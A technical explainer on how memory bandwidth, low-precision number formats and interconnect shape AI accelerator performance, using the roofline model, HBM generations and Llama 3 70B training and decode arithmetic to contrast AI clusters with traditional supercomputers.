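# Memory bandwidth, low-precision arithmetic and fast interconnect in AI accelerators, and how AI machines differ from traditional supercomputers

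## What accelerators, supercomputers and AI clusters are

An accelerator is a processor that does the bulk of a program's arithmetic under the direction of a central processing unit (CPU). Most accelerators in large machines are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images but suit any task that applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Operators join thousands of them into two kinds of machine. A traditional supercomputer mainly runs physical simulations, such as weather forecasts and nuclear models, and usually uses 64 bits for every number. An AI cluster trains neural networks or runs them for users, and needs 16 bits per number or fewer. The two share much of their hardware, but a machine that is good for one job can be poor for the other. Machine learning performance depends mostly on how fast a chip reads its memory, multiplies matrices in short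 number formats, and exchanges data with other chips.

### Accelerators and CPUs

Moving arithmetic to a separate chip is an old idea. MLSysBook's textbook chapter *AI Acceleration* cites the Intel 8087 of 1980, a companion chip that did floating-point arithmetic up to 100 times faster than software on the main processor. By 1989 Intel had built the same function into the main processor.

A CPU has to run any program quickly, including programs in which each instruction depends on the result of the last. Its designers therefore devote much of the chip to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to circuitry that controls the flow of instructions. GPU designers devote more of the transistors to arithmetic, as NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, explains in its programming guide. Each thread of instructions runs more slowly on a GPU, but the chip does far more work in total.

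The arithmetic units of an NVIDIA GPU are grouped into blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are roughly equivalent to CPU cores. The B200 GPU has 148 SMs in use, according to the Chips and Cheese hardware review *Nvidia’s B200*. Its successor, Rubin, has 224. Each SM contains many arithmetic units, so a whole chip has thousands.

Data reaches those units through several layers of memory. The registers are closest and hold the operands of the instructions being executed, and the caches come next. Both are made of SRAM, which is fast but takes up space on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, so its capacity is limited. Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues (2026) report in *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing* that NVIDIA data-center GPUs have 256 kB of registers per SM, unchanged since 2013, and about the same amount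 of first-level cache. A B200 has about 38 MB of registers in total.

Main memory sits outside the processor chip. Large GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM mounted beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. DRAM is slower than SRAM but denser and cheaper. According to NVIDIA, the Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of HBM and can move up to 22 terabytes per second (TB/s) to or from it. The Vera CPU that goes with it has 88 cores and up to 1.5 TB of ordinary low-power DRAM, which delivers at most 1.2 TB/s. The CPU therefore has about five times as much memory, while the GPU has about eighteen times the bandwidth.

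The remaining part is the set of links to other chips. Rubin's fastest links carry a combined 3.6 TB/s to and from other GPUs, about a sixth of its memory bandwidth. Google's TPU, the best-known accelerator that is not a GPU, has much the same basic design. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as basically a matrix multiplication core attached to a stack of HBM.

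### Floating-point numbers and rates

Nearly all of this arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. A group of exponent bits gives a power of two, and the remaining bits, the fraction, give the digits that follow a leading 1. For ordinary values,

value = (−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is a constant that lets the exponent field stand for negative powers as well. The number 6.5, for instance, is binary 1.101 × 2². Its sign bit is 0, its fraction begins 101, and its exponent, after subtraction of the bias, is 2.

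A format's exponent bits set its range, or how large and small its values can get, and its fraction bits set its precision, or how close together neighbouring values are. The 64-bit format FP64 has 11 exponent bits and 52 fraction bits, so it can hold values up to about 10³⁰⁸ with roughly 16 significant decimal digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, for values up to about 10³⁸ and seven digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 but has only 7 fraction bits, so it covers practically the same range with two or three digits. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 values are 2 apart. The exact result of adding 1 to 256 is 257, which is halfway between two BF16 values, and the standard rounding rule returns 256, so repeatedly adding 1 leaves the total at 256.

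A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number done per second, usually written with a prefix such as tera (10¹²), peta (10¹⁵) or exa (10¹⁸). A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format. NVIDIA lists the Rubin GPU at 33 teraFLOP/s for FP64 on its vector units and about a thousand times more, 35 petaFLOP/s, for training in a 4-bit format on its matrix units, which multiply small blocks of matrices in one instruction. Memory bandwidth is measured in bytes per second, so the number of values delivered depends on the size of each. An FP64 number takes 8 bytes and a BF16 number takes 2, so the same memory delivers four times as many BF16 numbers each second.

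### What a neural network computes

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A layer with P inputs and N outputs multiplies an N-by-P matrix of weights by a vector of inputs, which takes 2NP FLOP because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. If M input vectors are processed together, they form a second matrix, and the multiplication takes 2NPM FLOP.

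Neural networks consist mostly of matrix products, partly because the networks that won out were the ones that hardware could run at scale. As matrices grow, the arithmetic grows with the cube of their size but the data only with the square, so large products keep arithmetic units busy with relatively little memory traffic. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives this unusual property as a large part of the reason people chose such architectures.

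The transformer, the design behind current language models, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long vector. Every layer has an attention block, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Most of the computation in both blocks is multiplication by weight matrices. Attention also compares tokens with one another, and the computation for this grows with the square of the text's length. In training, it exceeds the rest only when the number of tokens is more than about eight times the vector length, or roughly 65,000 tokens for vectors of 8,192 numbers.

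Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has vectors of that length and serves as the example from here on. It has 80 layers and 70.4 billion parameters, 56.3 billion of them in the feed-forward blocks, by the count in How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*. The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, so it needs much more memory than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. Rounding to 70 billion parameters, Llama's weights take 140 GB at 16 bits each, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version is some 900 times the size of a B200's registers, so the weights must be stored in HBM and streamed into the chip each time it uses them.

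**Training.** Each training step processes a batch of text, about 4 million tokens for this model. The machine runs the batch forward through the layers to predict each next token, then measures the error. It works backward from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which is how much the error would change with each weight. Finally, a procedure called the optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

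The forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass takes 4, because each layer computes two matrix products of the same size as the one in the forward pass. One gives the gradient of the layer's weights, and the other gives the gradient passed back to the previous layer. The total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is a standard rule of thumb, and EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a guide from an open research group, credits OpenAI and DeepMind with confirming it by experiment. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which is reasonable for short texts.

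For the example model, the rule gives 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training corpus held about 15 trillion tokens, so the whole run takes around 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One TPU v5p chip running at its peak of 459 teraFLOP/s would need 435 years. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, 8,960 of these chips running at 40% of peak would need 44 days.

Training needs far more memory than the weights take up, but memory alone would not require so many chips. The optimizer keeps additional 32-bit numbers for each parameter, which take another 560 GB. The intermediate results needed for the backward pass take about 21 TB for the full batch if the machine saves four of them per layer. The extra chips provide more arithmetic capacity, but they must also communicate. Chips working on different parts of a batch must add up their gradients before any chip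 can update its copy of the weights, so every step involves heavy traffic between them.

**Prefill and decode.** Inference, which means running a trained model, needs only the forward pass and has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes all the prompt's tokens at once as a large matrix, and the computation resembles the forward pass of a training step. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

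For every earlier token, attention needs two sets of numbers, a key and a value. Inference software saves them in a KV cache and rereads them at every step, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* explains. Without the cache, the entire text would have to run through the model again for each new token. In the example model, each of the 80 layers stores keys and values for 8 "heads" of 128 numbers each, so a token adds 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 numbers, or about 160 kB at 8 bits per number. How To Scale Your Model puts the cache for a text of 32,768 tokens at 5.3 GB, and each user's text needs its own cache.

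During decode for a single user, the machine multiplies each weight matrix by one vector. Each new token takes about 140 billion operations and requires reading all 140 GB of 16-bit weights, plus the cache. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative AI has shifted the emphasis from matrix-matrix work towards this matrix-vector work and towards high memory bandwidth. When the machine serves many users together, one read of the weights covers all of them, but it must still read each user's cache separately.

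### What a simulation computes

Consider heat spreading through a block of metal. A simulation divides the block into a grid of cells, stores a temperature T for each cell, and advances time in small steps. At each step it applies the same formula everywhere:

new T = T + r × (sum of the six neighbouring temperatures − 6T)

where r depends on the metal, the size of the cells and the length of the step. That is nine operations per cell. A grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells and takes 8 GB in FP64, and a long run may sweep through it a million times. Weather and fluid-flow codes track more quantities with more elaborate formulas, but many of them follow the same pattern. When the grid is too big for one chip, each chip takes a block of it and swaps the values on the block's faces with its neighbours at every step. Hanindhito and colleagues regard the links between servers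 as arguably the weakest point in many scientific applications.

Some simulations, however, spend much of their time on dense matrices. NVIDIA reports that matrix multiplication often achieves the highest sustained FP64 rates in production codes, and that where matrices do not dominate, the movement of data through registers, caches and HBM limits performance.

Rounding matters in a simulation because each step starts from the rounded results of the one before. A single FP32 operation can introduce a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. A million such errors would add up to about 6% if they all had the same sign. If their signs were random, most would cancel, leaving about 0.006%. In FP64, the worst case is about one part in ten billion. Error growth also depends on the physics being simulated, since heat flow tends to smooth errors out and turbulence amplifies them.

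Subtracting nearly equal numbers can also make rounding errors large relative to the result. Suppose two neighbouring cells are at 300.0001 and 300.0002 degrees. FP32 values near 300 are about 0.00003 apart, so the program can get the difference wrong by almost a third. The heat flow between the cells depends on that difference.

### Traditional supercomputers and AI clusters

Supercomputers and AI clusters have a similar overall design. Both use servers with HBM and CPUs that direct accelerators, joined by a fast network over which programs pass messages. Steven Woo of the chip company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, that they are very similar at this level and that many supercomputing benchmarks run pretty well on AI clusters. The clearest difference is the number format. In the same article, Ashley Stevens of Arteris, another chip-design firm, says that science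 typically uses 64 bits and occasionally 32, while AI uses 8 or 16. The software also differs. Some scientific codes date from the 1960s and run only on CPUs, which is one reason for a supercomputer centre to keep many general-purpose processors, whereas an AI cluster runs a narrow range of programs built around matrix products. AI clusters also tie larger groups of accelerators closely together. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with the company's fastest links, and uses slower InfiniBand or Ethernet networks between racks. A cluster planned in Japan is to have 27,500 of these GPUs. Governments plan the largest supercomputers in programmes of about ten years and have long compared them by their FP64 speed in the TOP500 ranking, while a new generation of AI chips arrives roughly every year.

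## Working out what limits a computation

Every computation on an accelerator does arithmetic and moves data between memory and the arithmetic units. GPUs can do the two at the same time, so whichever takes longer sets the speed. The roofline model is the standard way to work out which takes longer. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson introduced it in *Roofline* (2009) for multicore CPUs. The model uses two figures from a chip's specifications and one property of the computation.

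### The roofline model

Suppose a computation does F operations and moves Q bytes to or from HBM. On a chip with a peak arithmetic rate of P and a memory bandwidth of B, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least Q/B seconds. The computation cannot finish before the slower of the two, so its rate in FLOP/s is at most F divided by the longer time. That simplifies to

attainable rate = min(P, B × I), where I = F/Q

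I is the computation's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved. On a graph of attainable rate against intensity, the limit rises in a straight line until B × I reaches P, then stays flat at P, like the outline of a roof. The corner is called the ridge point, and it lies at an intensity of P/B. Computations to the left of it are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed them up, while those to the right are compute-bound and would not benefit from more memory bandwidth.

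The H100, a GPU from 2022, multiplies BF16 matrices at up to 990 teraFLOP/s and has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, according to NVIDIA. Its ridge point in BF16 is therefore 990/3.35, or 295 FLOP per byte. A computation that does 100 operations per byte can reach at most 335 teraFLOP/s on this chip, a third of the peak.

P has to be the peak rate of the units that the computation can use. Only matrix products run on the matrix units. The H100's vector units, which handle everything else, do 67 teraFLOP/s in FP32, so their ridge point is just 20.

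### The intensity of four computations

Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes 2mnk operations. The chip must read both matrices and write the result, which comes to b(mk + kn + mn) bytes if each number takes b bytes. For square matrices with n rows and n columns,

I = 2n³ / (3bn²) = 2n / (3b)

so the intensity grows in proportion to the size of the matrices. For n = 8,192 in BF16, where b is 2, it is about 2,700 FLOP per byte. Products of other shapes follow from the general formula. In Llama 3 70B, a feed-forward weight matrix measures 8,192 by 28,672. When the model reads a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the product of the prompt's vectors with this matrix has an intensity of about 2,500.

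Multiplying an m × k matrix by a vector takes 2mk operations. Nearly all the memory traffic comes from reading the matrix, which is bmk bytes at b bytes per element. The arithmetic intensity is therefore about 2/b regardless of the matrix's size, or 0.25 FLOP per byte in FP64, 1 in BF16, 2 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. The chip uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Decode for a single user works this way, but serving several users together raises the intensity roughly in proportion to their number.

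Element-by-element operations do even less arithmetic per byte moved. Adding two arrays takes one operation for every three numbers moved, two in and one out, so the intensity is 1/(3b), or 0.17 in BF16. A transformer does this after every attention and feed-forward block, adding the block's input to its output.

The heat simulation updates each cell from its own temperature and those of its six neighbours, which takes nine operations. If the chip reads each temperature from HBM once per time step and writes the new value back once, the traffic is 16 bytes per cell in FP64 and the intensity is 9/16, or 0.56 operations per byte. This requires caches that hold each temperature until all seven updates that use it are done. Without caches, the chip would read seven numbers and write one for every cell, and the intensity would drop to 0.14. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses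 about 0.5 for a 7-point update of this kind.

### Arithmetic rates, bandwidths and ridge points of NVIDIA's GPUs

The table gives each GPU's peak rates in teraFLOP/s, with the ridge point in brackets in FLOP per byte. The FP64 rates are for the vector units, and the other rates are for the matrix units.

| GPU | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FP64 | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB (2020) | 2.04 | 9.7 (4.8) | 312 (153) | – | – |
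| H100 (2022) | 3.35 | 34 (10) | 990 (295) | 1,980 (591) | – |
| B200 (2024) | 8 | 40 (5) | 2,250 (281) | 4,500 (563) | 9,000 (1,125) |
| B300 (2025) | 8 | 1.3 (0.16) | 2,250 (281) | 4,500 (563) | 13,500 (1,688) |
| Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 33 (1.7) | 4,000 (208) | 17,500 (911) | 35,000 (1,823) |

All of these are dense rates, which apply to ordinary matrices; datasheets often list a figure twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Some datasheets also give totals for a whole server. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 datasheet* (2026) lists 64 TB/s and 36 dense petaFLOP/s in FP8 for eight GPUs, or 8 TB/s and 4.5 petaFLOP/s each. For the B300 server, NVIDIA lists 64 TB/s in one copy of the datasheet (2025) and 62 TB/s, or 7.75 TB/s per GPU, in another. The Blackwell chips in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks are about 10% faster in most formats than the server versions in the table.

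NVIDIA has changed Rubin's advertised memory bandwidth twice. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that NVIDIA first advertised 13 TB/s in 2025, then raised the target to 22 TB/s to catch up with a rival AMD chip. The higher target required memory faster than the industry standard for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. Suppliers had trouble making it, and SemiAnalysis expected the first chips to deliver closer to 20 TB/s. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA edited its specifications at the end of October 2026. NVIDIA's product page now lists 19.2 TB/s. Some of its other pages have listed 22 TB/s, including an HGX server page that labels the values preliminary.

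The cut did not change the arithmetic rates, so the ridge points rose. At 22 TB/s they would have been 1.5 FLOP per byte in FP64, 182 in BF16 and 795 in FP8. The same revision lowered the speed of Rubin's links to other GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026). Memory bandwidth per GPU fell further in the eight-GPU Rubin server than in the 72-GPU rack. The server's total fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU, which would put the FP8 ridge point near 1,080 if the arithmetic rate is the same.

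### Placing the computations under the roof

Multiplying each intensity by a chip's bandwidth, and capping the result at the arithmetic peak, gives these attainable rates in teraFLOP/s:

| Computation | FLOP per byte | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, n = 8,192, BF16 | 2,731 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Matrix-vector product, BF16 | 1 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Addition of two arrays, BF16 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
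| Grid update, FP64 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 10.8 |

The large matrix product is compute-bound on all three chips by a wide margin. On Rubin, its arithmetic takes 275 microseconds and its memory traffic takes 21. A square BF16 product becomes memory-bound when 2n/(3b) falls below the ridge point, which happens below about 890 rows and columns on an H100 and 620 on Rubin.

The matrix-vector product reaches half a percent of Rubin's BF16 peak because reading the 8,192-by-28,672 weight matrix takes 24 microseconds, while the arithmetic would take about a tenth of a microsecond. Storing the weights in FP8 would halve the time, but only because it would halve the number of bytes to read. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply the same model to all of inference. They find that prefill is compute-bound, while attention during decode is heavily memory-bound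 on essentially every current accelerator.

Element-by-element operations are easy to overlook because they account for so little of the arithmetic, but they can take significant time. At the end of an attention block, for example, the chip multiplies the vectors of the 4,096-token prompt by an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix, which takes at least 137 microseconds on Rubin, and then adds the result to the block's input. The addition involves less than 0.01% as many operations as the multiplication but takes 10 microseconds, because it moves 200 MB. Programmers save much of this time by fusing the two steps, so that the chip does the addition while the product is still in its registers instead of writing the product to HBM and reading it back.

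The grid update reaches only 1.9 of the H100's 34 teraFLOP/s, or under 6%, because the chip is already moving data as fast as it can. Such a low figure therefore doesn't mean the program is badly written, as it might in machine learning. Epoch AI, a research group, cites earlier estimates that common supercomputing workloads use between 5% and 20% of peak arithmetic and machine learning training between 20% and 70%. Much of that gap comes from the low intensity of the supercomputing workloads, as the roofline model predicts, though communication between chips also contributes.

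For the same reason, NVIDIA argues that a balanced GPU needs only enough FP64 arithmetic to saturate its memory bandwidth. The H100, B200 and Rubin all have FP64 vector rates between 33 and 40 teraFLOP/s. The argument holds for the grid update, which is still limited by memory on Rubin. It is weaker for more elaborate formulas, because FP64 code becomes compute-bound above 1.7 FLOP per byte on Rubin, compared with 10 on the H100.

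The argument fails on the B300, which has so few FP64 units that even the grid update is compute-bound. Matsuoka points out that its memory could supply enough data for about 4 teraFLOP/s, but the units can perform only 1.3. For a grid of a billion cells and a million time steps, the model gives a minimum of 80 minutes on an H100, 33 on a B200, 14 on Rubin and 115 on a B300. The B300's minimum is longer than the H100's even though the B300 has more than twice the bandwidth.

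### How arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth, a trend engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI found that across 47 machine learning accelerators released between 2010 and 2023, FP32 arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth took about four years to double. Over 13 years, those rates compound to roughly a 50-fold gain in arithmetic speed and a ninefold gain in bandwidth.

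Most of the split between arithmetic and bandwidth since 2020 in the table comes from the move to shorter formats. From the A100 to Rubin, the fastest dense rate rose from 312 teraFLOP/s in BF16 to 35,000 in FP4, a factor of 112, while bandwidth rose by a factor of only 9.4. Within BF16, the arithmetic rate grew by a factor of 13, not much more than bandwidth, and the ridge point has fallen since the H100. The FP64 ridge point has fallen a long way, because the vector rate grew by a factor of only 3.4.

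Shorter formats also reduce the number of bytes, so comparing ridge points across formats exaggerates the change. A fairer measure is the number of operations a chip must do for each number it moves, which is the ridge point times b. This was 306 for the A100 in BF16. For Rubin it is 911 in both FP8 and FP4, because moving to FP4 doubles both the arithmetic rate and the number of values per byte. By this measure, the demands on software have roughly tripled in six years, and the smallest square matrix product that can keep the matrix units busy has grown from about 460 rows and columns to about 1,370.

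Arithmetic throughput grows readily partly because circuits for shorter numbers take up less silicon, as Epoch AI notes, and matrix instructions spread the overhead of fetching data and instructions over many operations. Reading memory also takes far more energy than computing. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules to fetch 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, against a few picojoules for a floating-point operation on the chip. Those figures are for ordinary DRAM and an old manufacturing process. HBM needs considerably less energy because it sits beside the processor, but the difference is still large.

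### Where the model misleads

The roofline gives an upper limit, and real programs can fall well below it. One common cause is that the actual intensity is lower than the calculated one. The formula for matrix multiplication assumes that each matrix moves between HBM and the chip only once, but an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix in BF16 takes 134 MB, far more than an SM can hold. Software therefore computes the result in square tiles. A tile with t rows and t columns takes 2t²k operations and needs 2tk input numbers, so its intensity is t/b. For a 256-by-256 tile in BF16, that is 128 FLOP per byte, which is below Rubin's ridge point of 208. Much bigger tiles are impractical because the running totals for this one, at 32 bits each, already fill all 256 kB of an SM's registers. The multiplication can still be compute-bound because many SMs work on neighbouring tiles at once and share the data through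 a common cache. If software schedules the tiles badly, this sharing fails and the multiplication becomes memory-bound.

A chip can also run faster than the formula's limit when a small array is still in cache from the previous step, because it then hardly touches HBM. Drawing a separate roof for each level of memory, based on that level's bandwidth and the bytes transferred to and from it, corrects for this.

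The formula leaves out latency, the delay between requesting data and receiving it. To keep the memory busy, a chip must have enough requests under way to cover that delay. If a read takes 600 nanoseconds, sustaining 19.2 TB/s requires 11.5 MB of data to be in transit at every moment, or about 50 kB for each of Rubin's SMs. A program that adds up long arrays can easily issue that many requests, but a program gets only a small fraction of the bandwidth if it must finish each read before it has the address of the next.

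Fixed overhead limits small computations. Starting a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) takes a few microseconds. Adding two vectors of 8,192 BF16 numbers moves 49 kB, which takes less than 3 nanoseconds at full bandwidth, so the launch takes about a thousand times as long as moving the data. Decoding for a single user runs hundreds of short kernels per token. Software reduces the overhead by fusing kernels or by recording the whole sequence and starting it with a single launch.

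Hardware can also add overheads that its bandwidth figure doesn't reflect. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, the unit that copies blocks of data into an SM relies on a small record in memory that describes where the data is. A mixture-of-experts model keeps each expert's weights at a different address, so software has to rewrite the record and synchronize before loading the weights each time the chip moves to a new expert, as SemiAnalysis' *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* explains. Rubin accepts the new address as part of the copy instruction, which speeds up decode for small numbers of users.

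The formula also assumes that arithmetic and data movement overlap perfectly. If a program loads a block of data, computes on it and only then loads the next, the two times add up. The slowdown is greatest at the ridge point, where the two times are equal and the program runs at half the attainable rate. At ten times the ridge intensity, the loss is 9%.

Finally, the flat part of the roof is often lower than the datasheet suggests. Peak rates assume that every instruction combines a multiplication and an addition, which count as two operations. The grid update needs five plain additions and two combined instructions, so it does nine operations in the time the peak rate allows for 14, and cannot exceed 64% of peak even with unlimited bandwidth. On the B300, that turns the 115 minutes into about three hours. Chips also lower their clock speed when the matrix units draw too much power. SemiAnalysis'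 *Another Giant Leap* calls peak rates extremely hard to attain in practice and expects Rubin CPX, a variant that NVIDIA announced in 2025, to fall far short of its peak for this reason. Engineers who want a realistic roof therefore measure P with a large matrix product and B with a simple copy instead of using the advertised values.

### Finding the limit with a profiler

A profiler records what the hardware does while a program runs. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, for example, counts the operations a kernel executes and the bytes that cross each level of memory, and reports both as a percentage of the chip's maximum. It can also plot the kernel on a roofline chart. A kernel that uses most of the memory bandwidth and little of the arithmetic capacity is memory-bound, and one with the opposite pattern is compute-bound. If both percentages are low, neither bandwidth nor arithmetic is the limit,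 and the likely causes are latency, too little parallel work or poor overlap. Launch overhead appears on a timeline of the whole program as idle gaps between kernels on the GPU.

Suppose the heat simulation takes 11 milliseconds per time step on an H100, for a grid of a billion cells, when the roofline model gives a minimum of 4.8. The programmer cannot tell from the running time alone what to fix. If the profiler counts 32 GB of memory traffic per step, the kernel is moving 2.9 TB/s, close to the limit of 3.35, but it is reading many temperatures from memory more than once. Reordering the loop so that neighbouring cells stay in cache would reduce this traffic. If the profiler counts only 16 GB, the caches are working properly, but the kernel is using less than half of the memory bandwidth. It then needs more memory requests under way at once, for instance from more threads running in parallel.

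On most data-center GPUs, an administrator can also run a rough test without a profiler by lowering the processor's clock speed but not the memory's. A compute-bound kernel slows down in proportion, while a memory-bound one barely changes until the clock is so low that the arithmetic, or the chip's ability to issue memory requests, becomes the limit.

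## Judging memory bandwidth and capacity

Decode and many simulations run only as fast as memory can supply data. Memory capacity determines how many chips a model needs and how many users each chip can serve at once. A chip with more memory also gets more use out of its bandwidth, because each read of the weights can serve more users.

### How HBM works

A DRAM cell holds one bit as charge in a capacitor, and sensing that charge takes tens of nanoseconds. Manufacturers get high bandwidth by reading many cells at once and sending the data out quickly. An ordinary DDR5 memory module has 64 data wires that each carry 6.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 51 GB/s in total. Graphics memory for consumer GPUs sends data faster over each wire, up to 24 Gb/s in the GDDR6 generation and more in GDDR7, but heat becomes a problem. Hanindhito and colleagues report that GDDR6X chips run at over 100°C.

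HBM instead uses far more wires at a moderate speed. A circuit board has too little room for thousands of fast wires side by side, and neighbouring signals would interfere. Manufacturers therefore place HBM beside the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Each HBM stack contains up to 16 DRAM dies, connected by vertical wires called through-silicon vias. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, 32 times as many as the DDR5 module, so at the same 6.4 Gb/s it delivers 1.6 TB/s. It does not respond any sooner, however, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a read latency of 10 to 100 nanoseconds for both.

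They also list the maximum figures for each generation of HBM:

| Generation | Data wires per stack | Gb/s per wire | GB/s per stack | GB per stack | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 (2016) | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 | V100 |
| HBM2E (2019) | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 | A100 |
| HBM3 (2022) | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 | H100 |
| HBM3E (2023) | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 | B200 |
| HBM4 (2026) | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 64 | Rubin |

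HBM4 is the first generation to widen the interface. Its standard rate per wire is lower than the fastest HBM3E's, so the gain in bandwidth comes entirely from the extra wires. According to the announcement on Business Wire, the standard also allows lower voltages and doubles the number of independent channels per stack to 32, which lets the processor fetch from more places at once. Rubin has eight stacks of 36 GB. It needs each wire to run at 9.4 Gb/s, 17% above the standard rate, to reach 19.2 TB/s. The earlier target of 22 TB/s would have required 10.7 Gb/s.

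**Energy.** Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that an HBM4 stack uses 40 watts to deliver 1.6 TB/s, or about 3 picojoules per bit, and that a DDR5 module uses nearly ten times as much energy per bit. Reading Llama 3 70B's 8-bit weights (70 GB) once from HBM therefore takes about 1.7 joules. HBM provides less capacity per watt, roughly 1 GB compared with 5 GB for DDR5.

The price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half from 2022 to 2025. The HBM figures come from a 2024 bank report, so part of that rise was a forecast. Ma and Patterson attribute the rise in HBM's price to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks. They expect the two prices to keep diverging, even though all memory became more expensive in 2026. Patel and Singh cite an analysis by the International Energy Agency, which expects the HBM shortage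 to last until at least the end of 2027.

Memory capacity is limited because only so many stacks fit along the edges of a processor, and taller stacks are harder to cool. The capacity of each die is also growing slowly, since a smaller capacitor holds less charge and is harder to read. DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, is taking more than ten years. NVIDIA has even cut the specified memory of its eight-GPU Rubin server from 2.3 to 2 TB, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes tests of a successor with as little as 192 GB.

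### Decode for one user

A GPU that decodes for one user has to read every weight for each token, so its speed cannot exceed its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per weight:

| GPU | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Minimum time per token (ms) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 20.9 | 48 |
| B200 | 8 | 8.8 | 114 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 3.6 | 274 |

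At the earlier target of 22 TB/s, Rubin's minimum time per token would be 3.2 ms. The chip must also read the KV cache for each token. At 8 bits per value, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens is 1.3 GB, which adds little time, but the cache for 131,072 tokens is 21.5 GB and makes each token take 31% longer.

There are three main ways to generate tokens faster on the same kind of chip. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time it takes to read them, but this is only useful if the model stays accurate enough. Splitting the model across eight GPUs divides the reading time by eight, but the GPUs must then exchange results in every layer. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, the same way it processes a short prompt. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the large model reads its weights a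 third as often.

### Decode for many users

If the GPU decodes one token for each of B users at once, it does 2 × 70 billion × B operations for every 70 GB of weights it reads, so the intensity is 2 × B FLOP per byte. Arithmetic becomes the limit when this reaches the ridge point. For FP8 arithmetic, that happens at a batch of 911/2, or about 456 users, on Rubin and about 296 on an H100. Some software stores weights in 8 bits but computes in BF16, which lowers the figure for Rubin to 104 because BF16 arithmetic is slower.

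A mixture-of-experts model needs a much bigger batch. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 456 sends only about 14 tokens to each expert, and the intensity for that expert's weights is 28 instead of 911.

These figures leave out the KV caches, which users do not share. With W bytes of weights, C bytes of cache per user and F operations per token, on a chip with bandwidth BW and arithmetic rate P, each step takes at least

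step time = max( (W + B × C) / BW, B × F / P )

For texts of 8,192 tokens on one Rubin GPU, this gives:

| Users | Data read per step (GB) | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second per user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 3.7 | 269 | 269 |
| 32 | 113 | 5.9 | 170 | 5,400 |
| 162 | 287 | 15.0 | 67 | 10,800 |

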